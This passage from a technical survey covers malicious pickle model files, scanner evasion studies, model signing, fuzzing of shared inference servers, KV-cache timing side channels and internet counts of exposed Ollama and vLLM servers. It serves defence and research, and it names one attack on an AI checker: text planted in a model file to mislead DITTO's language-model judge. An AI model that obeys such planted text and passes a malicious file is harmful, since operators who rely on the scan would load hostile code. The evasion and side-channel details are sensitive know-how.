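3. It works backwards from the suspicious steps and keeps only the earlier steps they depend on.
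4. A language model reads what is left and decides whether it looks like ordinary model loading.

In one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two. The first imported a Python function that runs text as code, and the second called it with text the attacker had supplied. The third stage also improves accuracy. Without it, false alarms in the researchers' test rose from 7 to 50.

### Two studies of evasion

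Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, tested four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online service. They found 22 ways in which five common libraries package a pickle, for example inside an archive or a compressed file. They put an undisguised command in each, so that any scanner that reached the pickle should have detected it. In 19 of the 22 cases, none of the scanners detected the command.

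The researchers also made nine kinds of file that caused a scanner to stop with an error, and seven of these got past all four scanners. Finally, they searched Python and three widely used libraries and found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

The vendors' replies show why some of these gaps will stay open. Protect AI improved its service and paid the researchers $6,000, but more than 40 of their reports were still awaiting review. Keras's developers closed one route in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, said the behaviour was intentional. NVIDIA fixed one of two routes in its NeMo library but postponed fixing the other for a year, because it was "currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable."

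*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested four scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader on three malicious versions of each of 1,000 popular models, and on 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged or blocked, of 3,000 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
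| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling detected every malicious file but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its alerts are of little use. The restricted loader blocked every file of the first two kinds, which called functions from a package or file that the victim had downloaded with the model. It blocked only 39 of the 1,000 files of the third kind, which relied on the victim having installed a package that replaced a trusted part of Python. The pickle used a name on the loader's permitted list, but the installed package had made that name refer to the attacker's code.

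This third attack is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who can persuade a victim to install a package can usually run code on the victim's machine anyway. Zhou and Song had already got past PyTorch's restricted loader in 2025 with a model file alone, which is a more serious failure, although Pradhan and colleagues believe their attack is the first to do so. The 3,000 malicious files have limited variety, because the researchers used only about 20 malicious commands for each kind of attack.

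The researchers also uploaded samples to Hugging Face, where five scanners examined them. One scanner marked the first two kinds as suspicious, and none flagged the third. A hub's scanner had little chance of detecting the third kind, because the altered code was on the victim's machine, not in the model. Pradhan and colleagues therefore modified PyTorch's loader and Fickling to check the local Python installation for tampering, which improved both tools' scores. They planned to inform Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, but report no replies.

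The attacks in both studies exploit the gap between what a scanner examines and what the user's machine later runs. Developers can narrow this gap by scanning with the same loading code that the user will run, as DITTO does. They can also treat as unsafe any file that a scanner fails to read, which would have blocked most of the files that evaded detection by causing an error.

### Lists of permitted functions for each library

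PyTorch's restricted loader has one default list of permitted functions for all users. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 sampled repositories that offered models only in pickle format had at least one model that this list would block. They developed PickleBall to produce a separate list for each library.

PickleBall works these lists out from the library's source code. It starts with the model's class, the code that defines what the model contains. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits that function; otherwise, it permits the class itself. It repeats this for the type of every part the model can contain, and for the parts of those parts, until it finds no new types. A function that runs operating-system commands would not normally appear in this search, because no model has one as a component.

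PickleBall produces two lists, one of names that a file may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For version 11 of YOLO, Ultralytics' image-recognition library, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. The lists are sometimes too short because Python programs can give an object attributes that its class doesn't mention. When a file refers to something missing from the lists, PickleBall supplies an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training information that is never used again, and the placeholders allow these models to load.

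Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%). PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%).

PickleBall's advantage came entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader always rejected. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models for flair and 10 of 14 for PyAnnote, a speech library. It loaded only 19 of 63 for two versions of YOLO, mostly because the YOLO files use inconsistent names for the same code. Both loaders loaded all 76 models for sentence_transformers, the most downloaded library in the test.

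PickleBall takes about 14 seconds to analyse a typical library and slows loading by less than 3% on average. However, Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine permitted functions. They know of no such attack but did not rule it out.

### What a tool's own benchmark can show

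Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Over three runs, it caught every malicious file and raised an average of seven false alarms, a rate of 0.7%. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan could not scan about a fifth of the files. Among the rest, it missed 8.4% of the malicious files and flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones.

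DITTO's rivals did badly partly because of how its authors assembled the benchmark. The 959 harmless files include 706 that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled "unsafe" or given no valid result for. These hard cases are a useful test, but they don't show how often PickleScan raises false alarms about ordinary models. Nine of the malicious files demonstrate weaknesses that DITTO was designed to overcome. The other 83 come from the collection that Kellas and colleagues used, so PickleBall's and DITTO's perfect scores are not independent evidence.

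A perfect score on 92 files also leaves room for misses. If a scanner misses a share m of all attacks, the chance that it catches 92 in a row is

(1 − m)^92.

This is 5% when m is about 0.032. A scanner that misses 3% of attacks could therefore get a perfect score without unusual luck. This estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the benchmark, but real attackers will look for attacks that don't.

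The same tools score very differently in different studies. PickleScan caught every malicious model it could scan in DITTO's benchmark but none in the ShadowPickle test. PyTorch's loader rejected 1.8% of the harmless models in the ShadowPickle test, which were popular text generators. It rejected 37.7% of the harmless models in PickleBall's test, many of which came from libraries that define their own types. An operator can learn more from results for the library they use than from any overall percentage.

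DITTO's verdicts also depend on the language model that makes the final decision. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of its 20 false alarms across the three runs, the default model generated an explanation of why the file was harmless and then labelled it malicious. An attacker could also put text in a model file to mislead the language model. DITTO passed one preliminary test of this, which is too little evidence to rely on.

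### False alarms when malicious files are rare

About one file in eleven in DITTO's benchmark is malicious, so most alarms are correct (92 true alarms to 7 false ones, or 93%). Malicious files are much rarer on a public hub. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier scan of about 760,000 models that found 91 malicious ones, or roughly one in 8,000.

Suppose that a hub scans 100,000 files and that 10 of them are malicious. With DITTO's rates, the scanner catches all 10 and also flags 0.7% of the other 99,990, which is about 700 files. Only 10 of 710 alarms are real, or 1.4%. In general, if p is the share of files that are malicious, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless files that it flags, the proportion of alarms that are real is

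pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Even if malicious files were ten times as common, only about one in eight flagged files would be malicious. With the original number of malicious files and PickleScan's false-alarm rate from the same benchmark, the hub would have to check about 28,700 false alarms to find the same 10 files.

Nobody will investigate that many warnings, and users learn to ignore them, which Liu and colleagues call a "cry wolf" effect. Qin and colleagues found valid Hugging Face results for 8,859 recent pickle files, and 2,998 of these, about a third, had the label "caution". Users who see the label that often have little reason to treat it as a sign of danger. False alarms are much less of a problem for a company that loads a few models a year, because someone can read each report.

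The opposite mistake is to trust a reassuring label too much. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that names such as Keras's "safe mode" made them feel secure. The researchers had also found six previously unknown flaws that let a model run code despite such protections.

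### Signing a model

Scanners look for harmful content, while a signature lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a common format for signing models. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full release of its software.

The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. It then writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The publisher signs this manifest. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature. Changing a single byte of any listed file changes its hash, so the check fails.

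The user also has to specify whose signature to accept, because anyone can sign a model in their own name. OpenSSF's software supports ordinary key pairs, certificates, and Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign by logging in to an existing account. Publishers who use Sigstore don't have to protect a private key for years, but attackers can target their accounts instead. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that gave anyone who stole a single login token permanent signing access.

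A valid signature proves where the files came from and that they are intact, but not that they are harmless. Similarly, Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a software package registry gives a release uploaded with a stolen credential the same signature as a genuine one.

Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that publishers often leave out when they sign the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect people to edit those files.

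Operators often change the weights too, for example by converting them to a smaller number format. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change requires new hashes and a new signature. The original publisher's signature does not cover a converted copy, but an operator can verify the original, convert it, and sign the result with the company's own key.

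By 2026, signing models was more common than checking their signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process and machine-learning frameworks. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up signature checks themselves when a serving system downloads a model. One exception is a Kubernetes add-on, distributed by Red Hat, that verifies a model's signature before the program using it starts.

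### Choosing a defence

The first choice is to get the model from its publisher as safetensors. If the model comes only as pickle, the next choice is to load it with a restricted loader in a current version of PyTorch. If the loader rejects the file, converting it in a sandbox is safer than turning the restriction off.

An operator can convert a pickle to safetensors by loading it once on a temporary machine that has no network connection and holds no credentials, saving the weights as safetensors, copying out only that file and deleting the machine. Malicious code in the pickle may still run, but there is nothing on the machine to steal and the code cannot reach the serving system. It could alter the weights before they are saved, although a malicious publisher could have done that anyway. The method works only if the serving software has its own code for that type of model, because safetensors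 does not preserve Python objects.

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's safetensors copy | Code in the weights file | Poisoned weights; code or templates in other files |
| Restricted loading | Calls to functions outside the list | Flaws in the loader; altered packages on the machine; rejected harmless models |
| Scanning | Attacks that the scanner recognises | Unfamiliar packaging and functions; false alarms |
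| Sandboxed conversion | Access to the serving system by code in the pickle | Poisoned weights; models that need their Python objects |
| Signing, with a check before loading | Changes after the publisher signed | Malicious publishers; stolen accounts; unsigned files |

Scanning takes a few seconds at most, so it is worth doing first, but a clean result does not justify loading a pickle without restrictions. Operators also shouldn't assume that a hub has scanned a file. Hugging Face runs several scanners, but Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning at Kaggle, another large hub. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded malicious samples to GitHub and ModelScope, neither site flagged them.

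## Laboratory tests of shared inference servers

A scanner can judge a model file on its own, but some faults in an inference engine appear only when several people use it at once. The engine processes a batch of callers' requests in one pass, and requests that begin with the same text, or prefix, share cached results. Requests may also share a base model with several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise the model for one task or customer. (The most common kind is called LoRA.)

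Requests that share an inference server can affect one another. The engine may use the wrong cached results, delay one caller because of another's work, or crash on an unusual mix of adapters. A tester who sends one request at a time will not find these faults.

### How GRIEF searches for faults

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* describes GRIEF, a tool that researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University built to look for these faults. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of altered inputs on a system to see what breaks. Its input is a trace, a timetable of what several callers do, whereas most fuzzers alter a file or a single message. A trace might send a long request, send another with the same opening words three milliseconds later, and cancel the long one while the engine is still reading it.

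GRIEF alters a trace by shifting its timing, adding or removing events such as cancellations, or joining parts of different traces. For instance, it can join a trace that fills the cache to one that then puts the engine under heavy load. It keeps the traces that cause unusual behaviour and alters them further.

After each run, GRIEF checks for timeouts, slow replies, damaged answers and memory that the engine failed to release. Many of these alarms are harmless, because an engine can answer the same question differently even when nothing is wrong. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens with vLLM and SGLang even when the model always picks the most probable token. Rounding is a common explanation. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but adding the fours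 first gives 1,010. The order of the additions can depend on which requests share a batch, and a tiny difference in the result can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace and finds the first token at which the new answer differs from the old one. Suppose the original run produced "63" there and the replay produced "87". If the replay gave "87" a probability of 41% and "63" a probability of 40%, rounding could have changed which token was chosen, so GRIEF dismisses the alarm. If the probabilities were 95% and 0.1%, it would report a fault. For some faults, GRIEF also checks the engine's record of which requests used which parts of the cache.

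The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They report 15 potential flaws, of which the engines' developers confirmed 10, and two CVEs. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

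### A wrong answer with a disputed cause

The most worrying case is a vLLM flaw that seemed to let one caller's cached state change another caller's answer. To measure the effect, the researchers switched to a model with 8 billion parameters and gave it school maths problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times next to an ordinary request and ten times next to a request that triggers the flaw. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother, for a total of 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. The model answered 87 every time the problem ran alone, but 63 every time it ran next to the triggering request, because it left out the 24. The wrong answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so neither the user nor the operator had any reason to doubt it.

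The reported flaw, CVE-2026-7141, may not be a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks it as disputed, records that the proposed patch did not work, and quotes an outsider who thinks normal batching and rounding could explain the changed answers. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the dispute in late October and gave a severity score of 2.9 out of 10.

One of the researchers' results arguably supports the sceptic. The other caller's wrong answer stayed exactly the same when they tried three unrelated texts in the triggering request. If the model had read that request's cached data, different data should usually have led to a different answer, whereas rounding depends on the size and timing of the requests in a batch, not their content. On the other hand, the answers stayed correct alongside an ordinary request. vLLM has a setting that makes its output independent of the batch, and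 if the wrong answers persisted with it on, that would rule out rounding as the cause. For now, the case is weak evidence that callers' data can mix, and it does not show that one caller can read another's text.

The evidence of mixing is clearer in systems that reuse cached text from the middle of a prompt, such as a document that many users ask about. Engines normally reuse only prefixes, because the cached results for each token depend on all the text before it. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) tested mid-prompt reuse by caching a passage that followed a person's family name, then reusing only the passage in a new prompt. The model reproduced the name in 35 of 100 cases, and never did so when the original prompt contained no name. The developers of the testbed now build their reusable caches without any user's text in front.

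### One request that stalled everyone else's

In another of GRIEF's cases, a single client almost stopped a vLLM server that eight other clients were using. The client repeatedly sent the same valid request, with an unusual combination of parameters, one at a time. Before the interference, 3,618 ordinary requests received their first token, after a median of 12.1 milliseconds. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 did, after a median of 18.8 seconds, and then the other clients received nothing. Service returned to normal when the client stopped. The reported slowdown is 1,361-fold, although the two medians imply about 1,550-fold.

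The GPU had idle gaps while people waited, whereas in an ordinary queue it stays busy. The researchers traced the operating system and found that the unusual request made extra work for the CPU at every step, and that the system kept suspending the engine core, which handles everyone's requests. vLLM's scheduler can't run while the engine core is suspended, so it can't restore fairness during that time.

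A limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped this client. The researchers withhold the exact parameters but describe the case as "multi-completion interference", so a low cap on answers per request would probably help. Operators should also monitor how long callers wait for a first token, because this server stayed up and reported no errors.

A large model would probably slow down by a smaller multiple, because it is slower to begin with. If callers normally waited one second, a wait of 18.8 seconds would be about 19 times as long. A complete stall would be just as bad for a model of any size.

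### A crash that came late

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang in about two minutes. The 53-event trace that triggered it combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one of those adapters. SGLang could handle each condition alone, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters actually loaded, and an internal check then stopped the whole server. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server within about ten seconds.

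SGLang kept serving other requests normally between the cause and the crash, so the last entries in its log were for unrelated requests. The researchers used the recorded trace to reproduce the whole sequence. To diagnose such a crash, an operator needs a log of when each request arrived or ended and which adapter it used.

The small model made it possible to run many traces quickly, but it also left almost all of an 80 GB GPU free for the cache. In the example company's installation, the weights take up about 63% of the memory, so vLLM would discard cached results much sooner. An eight-hour test with a tiny model may miss faults that depend on this earlier discarding.

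### What response times reveal

Timing leaks are also harder to detect with small models. The engine replies sooner when a prefix is already in the cache, so someone who guesses a text and gets a quick reply may learn that another caller recently sent it. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the time difference grew with model size and prefix length, was negligible for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and shrank on faster GPUs and busier servers.

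PromptPeek, an attack presented in February 2025, rebuilt whole prompts by guessing one token at a time. It relied on a scheduler that served the request with the longest cached prefix first, so the order of the replies showed which guess was right. The 100% success rate that *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives for PromptPeek and two related attacks, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, is too high as a general figure. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, cites 62% exact recovery in InputSnatch's medical test. PromptPeek also recovered less text when more than about 200 people used the server, because the engine discarded cached prompts sooner. In a simulation in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), EarlyBird recovered 91.5% of tokens but needed about 119 queries per token.

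The newest tests seem to disagree about how reliably cached text can be detected on busy servers. Abu Bakar tested a vLLM 0.28 server that real users were also using and found that a randomly chosen cached request was faster than a randomly chosen uncached one about 65% of the time. Extra load lowered this to as little as 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But in *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) could nearly always tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache of a vLLM 0.26 server running at up to half its capacity.

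The two results are compatible because they come from timing different requests. Abu Bakar timed the request that contained the guess, and on a busy server other delays hide the time saved. Sun and Xiao also got poor results that way, so they timed requests waiting behind the guess. When the engine skips some work, every request in the queue can start sooner. On an idle server, 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests behind the guess finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Since the engine works in steps, a small saving can also move a waiting request into an earlier step, which is easier to detect than a few milliseconds.

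Sun and Xiao measure success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The table gives their scores for one guess about a 1,024-token text at a quarter and at half of capacity.

| What the attacker timed, and on which servers | Score |
|---|---|
| The guess itself, one server | −0.03 to 0.19 |
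| Requests around the guess, one server | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| The same, two servers, with a router that favours cached text | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| The same, four servers, with that router | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| The same, two servers used in turn | 0.45 |
| The same, four servers used in turn | 0.02 to 0.11 |

When a router uses the servers in turn, the guess often reaches a server that has not processed the text. Honest callers also lose much of the benefit of caching. SGLang 0.5.16 leaked in the same way as vLLM when it was idle or at a quarter of that load. At three-quarters of capacity, vLLM's scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mostly because it had already discarded the text.

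This attack can confirm a guess but does not reconstruct an unknown prompt, and its positive results are less reliable when most guesses are wrong. According to Sun and Xiao, a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one guess in 100 is in the cache, but this lower bound drops to 14% if only one in 1,000 is. The attack is more useful when there are few possibilities. In a test with a question-answering system, Sun and Xiao identified which of four passages another user had retrieved in 85% to 97% of cases, provided they knew when the user had asked.

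Large commercial services appear to be much harder targets. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, sent very long prompts to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and could not detect them from the timing of other requests sent just afterwards. Timing requests sent just after a guess therefore probably fails on these services, at least through the routes they tested. Providers also stopped sharing caches between accounts after an earlier audit found sharing between users on 7 of 17 commercial services. The example company's own installation is closer to the laboratory servers, because every request goes through one engine.

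A gateway can undo a provider's cache separation. *KeyPooling* (2026) points out that a provider separates caches by the identity it can see. The example company's employees all reach OpenAI through the LiteLLM gateway with the same key, so OpenAI sees one customer and may let them share a cache.

### What separation costs

The simplest defence against timing leaks is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM can do this with a salt, a value added to the hashes that label cached text. It stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash of its tokens and the previous block's label. Changing the salt in the first block therefore changes every block's label, so customers with different salts never match each other's blocks, even when they send the same text. The gateway should set the salt from the caller's verified identity. If callers could choose their own salt,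 anyone who learned a colleague's salt could use it to access that colleague's cache.

Giving each account its own cache reduces throughput by an amount that depends on how much text customers have in common. In *Isonomy*, separate caches kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing on one workload and 80.2% on another. Pennas and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which users repeated each other's text but never their own, and separation made the cache useless. Separate caches also take more memory. On the example company's model, 2,000 tokens of standard instructions take about 1 GB of cache, so twenty departments with separate caches would need about 20 GB for the same text.

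Several research groups have tried to keep the shared cache while hiding the leak. Delaying only the request that found cached text does not work, because the requests behind it still move up the queue. Sun and Xiao scored 0.96 to 0.99 against this defence. Adding random delays to every response does work, but the delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, to bring the score down to 0.1. *Where the Savings Go* also proves that the problem is general. If customers can notice any benefit from text that others have cached, that benefit reveals something about the text, so only the operator can gain from sharing if nothing leaks.

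The *Isonomy* system works within this limit. It uses the shared cache but delays each reply until the time it would have been ready without the other customers' text. Customers lose the faster replies, but the operator keeps about 98% of the throughput. Sun and Xiao could then score no more than about 0.07 by timing the guess itself. The system is meant for large services where callers cannot detect each other's load, so it would not protect a small server from someone who times the rest of the queue.

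Pennas and colleagues' CacheSolidarity lets a second customer reuse a text once, then restricts further sharing. Its performance is within 5% to 10% of that of full sharing, but it leaves about 4% of prompts unprotected. Sun and Xiao could still detect the first reuse, and found that the system's restrictions gave them another signal. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation where security must be absolute. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, found that only one of the attack papers it reviewed had tested its proposed defences on a production-scale system, so the performance loss in practice may differ.

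A salt does not reduce the risk of stalls or crashes. Operators can reduce those risks by capping the number of answers per request and loading only the adapters they need, but only a separate server keeps one group's requests entirely separate from another's. Instead of paying for a second copy of its large model, the example company could run a smaller model on a separate server for the legal and personnel departments. The other departments could share the large model, each with its own salt.

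## Internet scans: how many model servers are exposed

Salts and separate servers keep callers apart only if the operator controls who can send requests, and many model servers accept requests from anyone on the internet. Researchers count these servers by scanning the internet. Their figures for Ollama alone range from just over 1,100 to about 300,000, mostly because they counted different things over different lengths of time. Comparing figures from different teams therefore rarely shows whether the problem is growing.

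### How a scan recognises a model server

A scanner first tries to connect to a port, one of the numbered channels on which a machine's programs wait for traffic. Ollama normally uses port 11434 and vLLM port 8000. A successful connection shows only that some program is listening, so the scanner then requests a page and checks the reply for a signature, a feature typical of one program. This can be a page title, a header or a phrase, such as "Ollama is running" on Ollama's home page.

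Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, add a third step, requesting the server's list of models and counting the server only if the response makes sense. A signature alone can match other software. For example, vLLM responds to a request for its home page with the same "Not Found" message as most other programs built with FastAPI, so Xie and colleagues also look for the name vLLM.

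Scans also miss servers. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers in Censys' *Ollama Drama* were not on the default port. Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, checks all 65,535 ports, but many researchers check only the usual ones. A scanner can try every address in IPv4, the older address system, but IPv6 has far too many addresses for that. Xie and colleagues searched promising IPv6 ranges and found 281.9 million devices, only one of which was a confirmed Ollama server. They warn against concluding that exposure is rare, because most of the devices were routers, which few people use to run models.

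A server that answers a scanner is reachable. It is unauthenticated if it also carries out requests from callers without a key, such as listing its models or answering a prompt. It is exploitable if its software version and settings leave a flaw that an attacker can use. An attacker can misuse an unauthenticated server even without such a flaw.

Many reachable Ollama servers do not answer prompts. Censys sent two questions to 10,600 of them, and about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. In another scan, summarised in FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*, 31% of more than 5,200 Ollama servers answered a prompt. That scan began with public records of website certificates, so it probably missed many home servers, which often have no certificate. A server may fail to answer because it is slow or has no model installed. Cisco's researchers found just over 1,100 Ollama servers, of which about 20%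 were hosting models, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). Servers without models are still at risk, because a stranger can tell Ollama to download a model and then use it.

### What the count of 320,102 includes

Hou and colleagues made the broadest of these counts. On April 20, 2025, they used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 320,102 services running fifteen programs. They took 158 API endpoints from the programs' documentation and called them without a key on a sample of services from each program except FastAPI and the chat program AnythingLLM, which have no standard set of endpoints to test.

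The table gives their results for seven programs. The last column multiplies each program's response rate by the number of services found.

| Program | Services found | Answered without a key | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80%) | 125,000 |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) | 200 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14%) | 3,400 |
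| ComfyUI, an image-generation interface | 15,219 | 42 of 375 (11%) | 1,700 |
| Gradio, a tool for web demonstrations | 9,729 | 60 of 370 (16%) | 1,600 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (3%) | 170 |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 36 of 353 (10%) | 430 |

For all thirteen tested programs, the same calculation gives about 133,000 unauthenticated services, or 43% of all services found. Ollama accounts for 94% of the unauthenticated services. The headline total is therefore a poor measure of how many services a stranger could use.

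The total also includes many services that are not model servers. Programs that run or serve models make up 172,476 of the services (54%). Another 118,569 are web interfaces for chatting or making images, and 29,057 are developer tools such as Jupyter, a notebook for writing and running Python that is often used for work unrelated to language models.

Some of the search signatures look weak. Hou and colleagues searched for vLLM by page title, but vLLM's home page is a short error message with no title, so their 6,077 results may include pages that only mention vLLM and leave out many plain vLLM servers. They searched for Jan, a chat program, by the title "Jan" on port 3000, whereas Xie and colleagues give its port as 1337. The title "Jan" could also match a personal website or a calendar. Hou and colleagues checked some results by hand, but only 1.3% of the 380 Jan services they sampled responded.

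One machine can also host many services. One domain accounted for 6,206 services on two addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to hosting companies that reuse one template, but a decoy that imitates many programs could produce the same pattern.

Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75% listed their models, 57% responded to requests for text, 67% responded on the endpoint that downloads a model, and 28% responded on the endpoint that deletes models. Hou and colleagues sent only harmless requests, so a response from the deletion endpoint does not prove that a deletion would have worked. Only 2% of servers gave their version number. The researchers attribute this to hardening, but a fault in the probing seems more likely, since 75% listed their models and Ollama's own software requires no login for either request.

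### Why counts of Ollama servers differ

After an ordinary installation, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, although Hou and colleagues describe it as public by default. *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting is enough to expose it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published this study with Censys in January 2026. Over 293 days, they recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

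That number includes every host seen during the study, but far fewer were online at the same time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. An attacker could rely on about 23,000 hosts (13%), which each appeared more than 100 times and together produced 76% of all observations.

A cumulative count can include the same server more than once, because many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. A server whose address changed every week would appear as about 42 hosts in 293 days, so about 4,200 such servers could produce a total of 175,000. The share of duplicates is unknown, but 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections.

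More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, meaning that the model can generate requests for actions such as searching files or running code. SentinelLABS considers open servers with tools the most serious risk it found. However, advertised tool use does not show that a stranger could run anything on the server, because Ollama passes the model's requests to the client program, which controls whether they are carried out.

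Other teams each scanned only once. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* used Shodan, another search engine for connected machines, and about 7,600 of the Ollama servers it found were in the EU. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, describes a scan by Rapid7 that read the servers' lists of models. Cyera gave a much higher figure when it disclosed Bleeding Llama, the memory leak in Ollama.

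| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Services in a search index | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | All hosts seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | Hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Servers in a search index | About 25,000 |
| Cyera | 2026 | Exposed servers | About 300,000 |
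| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | November 10, 2026 | Open servers on one day | 7,675 |

The sources in the table counted different things, so their figures don't form a trend. Hou and colleagues counted index entries, which can include machines that have gone offline, while Rapid7 counted servers that were open on one day. The number of open Ollama servers therefore may not have fallen by 95% between April 2025 and November 2026. The persistent hosts and the counts from April and November 2026 suggest that a stranger could use between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of Ollama servers on a given day. Cyera's figure is hard to reconcile with that range unless it includes many short-lived, duplicate or false entries.

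Decoys also add false entries to scan results. The fraud-detection company Vectoral runs 14 servers that imitate badly configured copies of LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama (Lenhard, 2026, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*). A scanner that cannot tell them from real servers would count all 14 as open.

Rapid7 counted only 7,675 servers, but on 4,209 of them (54.8%) the model list contained signs that strangers had been there, such as models downloaded from a bare internet address. Some of these entries dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had probably not checked their lists. About 79% of the servers also listed a model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in to Ollama on such a server, a stranger might be able to use the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many owners had signed in.

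Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a wider count from September 2026 by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. It found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Such a gate usually refuses the request and prompts for credentials through HTTP. The other 98% are reachable, but some may still require authentication, because a program with its own login page sends that page as an ordinary reply, and vLLM checks its key only on some addresses.

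### Growth and old versions

Two counts by the same scanner are a better guide to growth. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found AI-related software on 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. An earlier preview by Censys (2026) put the numbers at about 183,000 and 294,000. Pogorelec's figures are roughly 10% lower, but the growth rate is almost the same.

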